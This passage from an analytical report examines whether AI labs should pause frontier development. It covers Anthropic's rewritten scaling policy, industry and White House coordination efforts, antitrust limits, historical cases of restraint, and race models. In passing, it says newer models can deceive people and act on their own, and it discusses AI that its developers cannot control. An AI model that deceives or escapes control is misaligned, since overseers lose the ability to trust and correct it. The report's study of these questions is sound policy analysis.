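Critics of the rewrite pointed out that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy as binding. The company's own language encouraged that view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment". Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, and it published each change. But most people who hear that a company will update a safety promise expect it to change the details, and the rewrite changed the central part.

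The people with the best reason to complain may be those who joined Anthropic because of its promise to stop. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract recruits, that promise presumably attracted some. Some of them probably turned down other offers because of it, and they can't easily undo that decision.

A second criticism is that a promise dropped under competition was never worth much. A company without rivals loses little by pausing, so only competition could have tested the promise, and Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested. This criticism seems right about the pause but less fair to the policy as a whole, which had by then led Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the policy's successes, and it worked only because employees believed the company would otherwise have to stop.

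Defenders of the rewrite reply that a promise nobody would keep is worse than an honest one. Governments might put off regulation because they believe companies will stop on their own, and other companies might plan around a pause that never comes. If Anthropic's managers had privately concluded that they would not stop while OpenAI and Google continued, they were right to say so before reaching the threshold. But this argument defends only the announcement, not the conclusion, and a company that can't keep a promise has usually made some of the choices that put it in that position.

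The argument became much angrier in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute published a statement on November 18 condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The signatories included the author Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. The account of those private conversations comes from Tegmark.

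Anthropic has since been more cautious than its policy required. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

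Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

These measures support the defenders' claim that a company can be careful without a binding promise. They are also hard to reconcile with the argument for the rewrite, since Anthropic delayed alone in a race where Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He evidently thinks a six-week delay is short enough to risk. The old policy would have made Anthropic wait until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took.

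### From one lab's promise to everybody's

Anthropic argued in *When AI Builds Itself*, in June 2026, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is". By then the company was looking for ways for several companies to slow down together, and was no longer discussing how it might stop alone.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin on any particular date.

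Some signatories wanted more. Axios reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared an explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, but each can gain by going faster whatever the others choose, so they all go fast.

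In the textbook version of this problem, the players choose once and can't see what the others are doing. AI companies choose again every few weeks, so one that breaks an agreement can expect the others to do the same. This makes cooperation easier, provided the companies can detect a violation before it gives anyone a decisive advantage.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic made a unilateral promise only on the first, which is detection. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents, and it called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei compares these evaluators to the banking supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The second step is common standards and limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, and the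 third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

He also thinks a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anybody or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little by studying them for longer. That helps explain why Anthropic found it easy to promise a pause in 2023, when it had no immediate reason to pause.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed the employees' letter. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, called the letter naive about China, and asked why the industry needed the US government to stop work it could stop itself.

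### The competition-law obstacle

Competition law partly answers the last of those complaints. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to release stronger models for six months, customers could argue that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

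Good intentions may not protect AI labs from antitrust law if they agree to hold back together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. An AI pact would differ in important ways, and no court has ruled on one, but a company's lawyers would raise the case.

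Competition law still lets each company slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, as long as the companies have not agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026 without any known agreement. Competitors may also lobby the government together, so a public letter to Washington is legally much safer than a private deal. A company therefore has good reason to cite competition law when it declines to sign a joint pause, but not when it refuses to pause by itself.

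### The White House accord and what it requires

President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) writes in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term. Amodei says the steps advocated in the accord were similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted.

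In December the White House added deadlines, and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could eventually make a slowdown easier to verify, but none of these deadlines requires anyone to train or release models more slowly.

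Anthropic wants Congress to go further. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development more generally. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules. In October, the company promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These are proposals, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

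| Commitment | Who made it | Does it require anyone to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix to the RSP, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, or if all relevant rivals can show strong safety |
| Preparedness Framework, as applied in August 2026 | OpenAI | Yes, at the Critical level, while it works out safeguards |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic | It chose the delay and can end it |
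| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Anthropic | Yes, briefly, as an experiment |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Individual employees | No |
| White House accord | Six companies have accepted the December deadlines | No |

The companies wrote every rule in this table that slows anyone down, and they can change those rules. Anthropic's board can approve a new RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need only publish it by the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write the framework themselves, and Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a separate document from the RSP. Even the US government's export-control order of June 2026 concerned only who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not stop Anthropic from training the next model.

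## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much delay restraint buys

Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead, so the promise's value depends on how long leads last. In the cases so far, they lasted from a few days to 16 years.

| Case | Kind of restraint | Follower lag | Capable rivals | How the capability spread | What people did with the time |
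|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Attempted pact not to publish | Days | One, in Paris | Independent rediscovery, then publication | Nothing, because the pact failed |
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Government secrecy | 4 years | One main rival | Demonstration effect, spies, Soviet research | The two governments reached no agreement |
| Public-key cryptography (RSA), 1973–77 | Secret method | 3 years 4 months | A handful of academics | Independent rediscovery | GCHQ made little use of it |
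| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–90 | Secret method | About 16 years | Many academics | Independent rediscovery | IBM protected DES, but other ciphers stayed weak |
| Gene cloning, 1972–73 | One laboratory skipped the last step | About 9 months | At least one team | Publication of a key method | Berg organised a conference on hazards |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Joint halt to some experiments | None, as everyone stopped for 7 months | Few, all taking part | It did not spread | Biologists agreed on safety rules |
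| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged release | 6 months | More than five groups | Publication | Researchers studied misuse and detection |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Private weights | 7 months | A few rich companies | Publication, demonstration effect | OpenAI policed its customers |
| LaMDA, 2021–22 | No release | At most 18 months | Several companies | Publication, staff leaving | Google improved it, but outsiders could not prepare |
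| Claude, 2022 | No release | At most 8 months | Several companies | Rivals' own work | Anthropic did safety research |
| o1, 2024–25 | Secret method | 4 months | Several companies | Demonstration effect, DeepSeek's research | OpenAI kept a commercial advantage |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited release | Disputed, from 16 days to several months | At least one at first | Rivals' own progress | Defenders found over 10,000 flaws, many still unpatched |
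| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Some training stopped for two weeks | Near zero | At least one | Does not apply | OpenAI improved its monitoring |

The counts of rivals are rough, and the lags for LaMDA and Claude are upper limits.

### What goes with a long lag

The atomic bomb took four years to copy largely because it needed heavy industry. Soviet scientists had detailed stolen information by 1945, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Cost similarly slowed efforts to match GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, but people without a large budget waited 23 months for the weights of a comparable one.

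The cryptographic secrets needed no factories, yet one lasted 16 years. Nobody had told outsiders there was anything to find. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, announced GPT-2, GPT-3, o1 and Mythos Preview, and another model matched each one within seven months by at least one credible measure.

Keeping quiet about a discovery's existence therefore probably helps, but the case of the first Claude suggests that it doesn't help much in AI. Anthropic drew little attention to the model in 2022, and ChatGPT still arrived within about eight months, because OpenAI was already building its own models. The most important factor seems to be whether anyone else is already working on the same approach when the leader holds back. The number of rivals is a poor guide to this. In 1939 a single group in Paris was only days behind Columbia, while a whole academic field studied DES for 13 years before anyone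 found what IBM knew.

People used the time best when they had a definite job and the means to do it. IBM could strengthen its own cipher, and Mozilla could repair its own browser. The volunteers who maintain open-source software also had a definite job, but there were too few of them to do it. During the American nuclear monopoly and Google's years with LaMDA, it was never clear what outsiders were supposed to do before the time ran out.

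### The missing cases

An average lag calculated from this table would be misleading because the cases aren't representative. Seven of the 13 come from three AI companies since 2019, and the older ones are famous, often because they involved a race or a scandal. The table also omits secrets that held, so it probably understates how long a well-kept secret can last.

Private restraint usually leaves no record either. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission releases more neutrons than it uses, and vowed to tell no one. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) tells this story and says it is plausible that other physicists did the same. We know about Rotblat because he changed his mind when war broke out and told his colleagues.

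There is also a bias in the other direction. A company that holds something back has little reason to mention it if a rival releases the same thing that week, and counting such cases would shorten the typical lag.

### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leading lab would reach some capability in month 0. If it holds back for T months, it gets there in month T instead. If the next unrestrained rival is L months behind, that rival gets there in month L. The capability first exists on whichever date is earlier, so:

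delay = the smaller of T and L

With a 12-month lead, a six-month pause delays the capability by six months, and the leader is still six months ahead afterwards. With a three-month lead, the same pause delays it by only three months, because the rival then has the capability too. The leader loses its position during the second half of the pause without delaying the capability any further.

Now suppose three labs would reach the capability in months 0, 1 and 5. The table shows what a six-month pause achieves, depending on which labs join.

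| Who pauses for six months | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Month 1 | 1 month |
| The second lab | Month 0 | None |
| The first two labs | Month 5 | 5 months |
| All three | Month 6 | 6 months |

The second lab does not delay the technology by pausing alone, but if the leader has already stopped, the second lab's pause adds four months of delay. This is a good reason for each company to offer "we will stop if you do".

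For a single AI company, L is now probably only weeks, since three companies were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. For all American companies together it is longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, so a year-long pause by every American developer would delay the frontier by about seven months. The delay would be four months at the short end of Epoch AI's range and the full year at the long end.

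Governments can try to make L larger. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading export controls and training on American models' answers. A lead of that size would allow a much longer pause, but an American company could instead use it to go faster with less fear of being caught up with.

### Why more rivals mean a shorter wait

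The leader usually doesn't know L, so one way to estimate the delay is to treat each rival's remaining time as random. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. The chance that a given rival has still not arrived after t months is then e^(−t/24). If there are n rivals and their times are independent, the chance that none has arrived is that number to the nth power, or e^(−nt/24). The time until the first rival arrives is therefore also exponential, with a mean of 24/n months. With 12 rivals, the first would arrive after two months on average, compared with two years for a single rival.

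A pause of six months then buys (24/n) × (1 − e^(−6n/24)) months on average.

| Rivals | Average wait for the first | Average delay from a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4.7 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 3.1 months |
| 12 | 2 months | 1.9 months |

Even with a single rival that needs two years on average, the pause buys less than six months, because the rival sometimes gets lucky.

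The assumptions are crude. With exponential times, a rival that has worked for a year is no closer to success than one that started this morning, which fits the search for an unknown idea better than a scheduled training run. AI companies are also far from independent. They buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, so they tend to be early or late together. In the extreme case where all 12 rivals would finish on the same day, they shorten the wait no more than one would.

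More rivals may also make each lab move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. In Gan's main scenario, each lab devotes 11% when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. Because Gan chose the settings to produce the 50% figure for three labs, the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

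### Followers that learn from the leader

The delay formula treats L as fixed, but a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would end the supply of both.

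If a gap of four to eight months takes 12 months to close, the follower is moving at a third to two-thirds of its usual speed. A year-long American pause would then delay the technology by the whole year instead of seven months.

*America First*, a newsletter essay about whether the United States could slow AI alone, takes the idea further. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing those models might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation. It also notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use, and that nobody has measured how much of a given Chinese model comes from American work. DeepSeek's R1 is a reason to doubt the dependence, since DeepSeek published the algorithm behind it seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

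Followers can still learn from a leader that stops training but keeps selling its best model. If the leader stops selling but keeps training, its lead grows, and the dangerous capability still arrives just as soon.

A lab may also make up some of the delay later. Chip production and data centre construction continue while a lab pauses, so it resumes with more computing power. In Gan's model, where computing power doubles every six months, a lab that halves the share it uses to improve its models takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If a pause delays one model by six months and extra chips then let the lab make up half the lost time, later models arrive only three months late.

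### Whether rivals speed up or copy the restraint

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can make its rivals speed up or slow down, depending on how large the commercial prize is compared with what each lab would be worth without it. In the main scenario, three labs race and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%.

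Most of that fall in risk, from 75% to 57%, would have happened even if the rivals had not reacted. Each lab contributes a third of the hazard in Gan's model, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% if the other two had continued exactly as before. The starting figure of 75% is an assumption, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. But, as in the earlier example of four developers, a lone pause removes one source of danger even if it hardly changes when the technology first arrives.

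In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down development at any time and can see how far the other has got. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

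If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and restraint can last without government intervention. The leader then runs some distance ahead of safety research and stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. For risks in between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. A public pause might help in that range by changing those expectations.

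Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay before one firm can see what the other has developed internally. A longer delay lets a firm get further ahead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. This is a practical problem, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have had unreleased models stronger than the ones they were selling.

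An experiment suggests that a firm's position in the race affects its caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing which would be the last. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. If companies behave the same way, the lab to worry about may be the one that paused, because it could resume from behind and cut corners. But the comparison is loose, because volunteers in a short game have no safety staff, lawyers or shareholders.

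### When everybody else gets the capability

The date when a capability first appears is only one of the dates that matter. An AI system that its developer cannot control is dangerous as soon as it exists, but criminals without their own model have to wait until somebody sells them access without effective safeguards or publishes the weights.

Suppose the leader would have a capable hacking model in month 0, and an open-weight developer working from its own ideas would publish an equally good one in month 5. A three-month pause by the leader may delay the first such model, but anyone could still download one in month 5. The pause would also delay wide availability if the open-weight developer had planned to learn from the leader's model.

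Limited release tries to keep a capability from most people for longer without changing when it first arrives. GPT-2's staged release did this for about six months. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic was trying to use the time between first arrival and wider access to help defenders. A developer worried about criminals might therefore prefer to build a model and restrict it, while one worried about losing control has more reason not to build it.

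### Whether a pause by Anthropic would move others

In June 2026, Anthropic rejected the idea of one lab pausing alone. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the company's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, agreed that one lab could accomplish little by pausing. OpenAI also said no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

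Supporters of a lone pause think this ignores how people would react, and that the alarm a pause would raise matters more than the months of delay. A company that gives up billions of dollars because it thinks its technology is too dangerous is much harder to ignore than one that publishes another essay about the danger. One proposal is for Anthropic to stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it has stopped, and ask the other labs to join. Most competitors would have little time to pull far ahead in three months.

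Supporters of restraint have some evidence that others might listen. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei argued in September for slowing frontier AI development, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Supporters also note that Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers by defying the Pentagon.

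Critics reply that refusing one customer's demands is very different from stopping all work on better models. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, it could no longer pay for the computing power its safety research needs. They also think the company could use a pause as a warning only once. If nobody followed, it would have lost its position, and people would take a second warning less seriously.

Other critics object mainly to a pause without proof. If Anthropic announced that its models were too dangerous but could not show why, many people would conclude that it had made a strange business decision. These critics want Anthropic to try every fix it can think of first. If the fixes failed, they would have it ask independent testers to confirm the danger, show the evidence to competitors and governments, and propose a draft law. They think a pause made this way is much more likely to work, though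 Anthropic's habit of secrecy would make it difficult.

Critics of a national pause think it would shrink the United States' lead over China and leave less time for safety work later, when a few extra months could matter most. Some supporters answer that China might slow down too, because it would have less reason to hurry or fewer American models to learn from. The critics accept that this could happen but still expect the lead to shrink.

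The historical record gives limited support to the case for holding back. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, several other groups that had built similar models held theirs back too. In 1974 biologists everywhere followed a request for restraint from 11 scientists. But in both cases the people who copied the restraint had little money at stake. Governments have tended to respond to the capability itself, and not always by slowing down. President Truman's announcement that America would build a hydrogen bomb prompted the Soviet government to start drafting its own plans. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of crippling governments was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, so the warning had at least as much to do with rivals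 catching up as with anyone's restraint.

A pause backed by strong evidence would probably change some minds in government and might persuade one or two American competitors to join. In the example with labs at months 0, 1 and 5, persuading just the second lab would extend the delay from one month to five. The case for an unexplained pause is much weaker.

### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several developers can release a dangerous technology, the one most optimistic about it effectively decides whether it is released. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when none of the developers is selfish or reckless.

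In their model, N people each want to act only if acting would be good for the world. The true value of the action is V. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it, with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, then a person correctly decides against a harmful action with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one person goes ahead is:

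P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues give the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. The governments' restraint kept the mechanism secret only until outsiders who disagreed with them worked it out.

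The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent. If a pact would be good for the world (V = +1) and any of five people can block it, the chance that somebody does is 58%. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 fits this pattern. Joint pauses have the same weakness, since the company that sees the least need for one can ruin it.

By contrast, a company that pauses alone does not impose its judgement on anyone, because the others remain free to continue. So the curse justifies extra caution before releasing or training something dangerous, but it is a poor argument against pausing alone.

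Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence, though this is awkward if the evidence is dangerous. They can also act only if the benefits look clearly larger than zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two people and 1 for four. Finally, they can defer to a vote or an institution, as biologists did when they waited for the Asilomar conference. In the model, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

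AI companies differ from these imaginary people in two ways. They gain financially from going ahead, so they probably err towards optimism, which makes the problem worse. But they also read the same research and run similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten people made identical errors, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 82% back to 16%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, rejects the proposed remedies because acting without permission seems to have turned out well historically. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies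 may have been too deferential to authority, so that defying it did good. Neither answer settles what the record shows. But the reply is less convincing for technologies that could cause irreversible disasters, because past successes are little evidence about the risk of a mistake that can't be undone.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A lead can also let a team take more precautions and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution makes winning less likely. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers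 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins and sets its safety according to its lead over the second, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls by half, a winner with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk drops to 40%. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), again capped at 1. The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when µ is 1.

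| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

As one would expect, having more teams makes the race more dangerous and less enmity between them makes it safer. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress also adds to the danger, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions it would have less reason to cut if it didn't know.

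This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The difference comes from timing. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so information about a rival can only help a team decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other continuously, so a firm that can see its rival stop has a reason to stop too. AI companies now release models every few weeks and watch one another closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong and colleagues' model is therefore not a good argument against letting outsiders inspect AI labs.

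Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with one winner, in which only the winner can cause a disaster and nobody learns from anyone else. If their model is roughly right, a leader should use its lead to take precautions with the system it is building. A pause that shrinks the lead without making that system safer would give the leader more reason to cut corners when it resumes.

How much a lead can improve safety depends on how quickly safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the lead over a rival as a deadline. In its scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the leader can take up to 12 months longer before a rival overtakes it, so the deadline is 30 months. By then, safety research must have made the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1%. This would take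 at least 17.2 months, even if the lab devoted all its computing power to safety.

So even if safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the lab might still meet the deadline, though it would also need computing power for development. With a lead of one month instead of 12, that minimum rises to about 91%. Gan's assumption about productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guesses, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.
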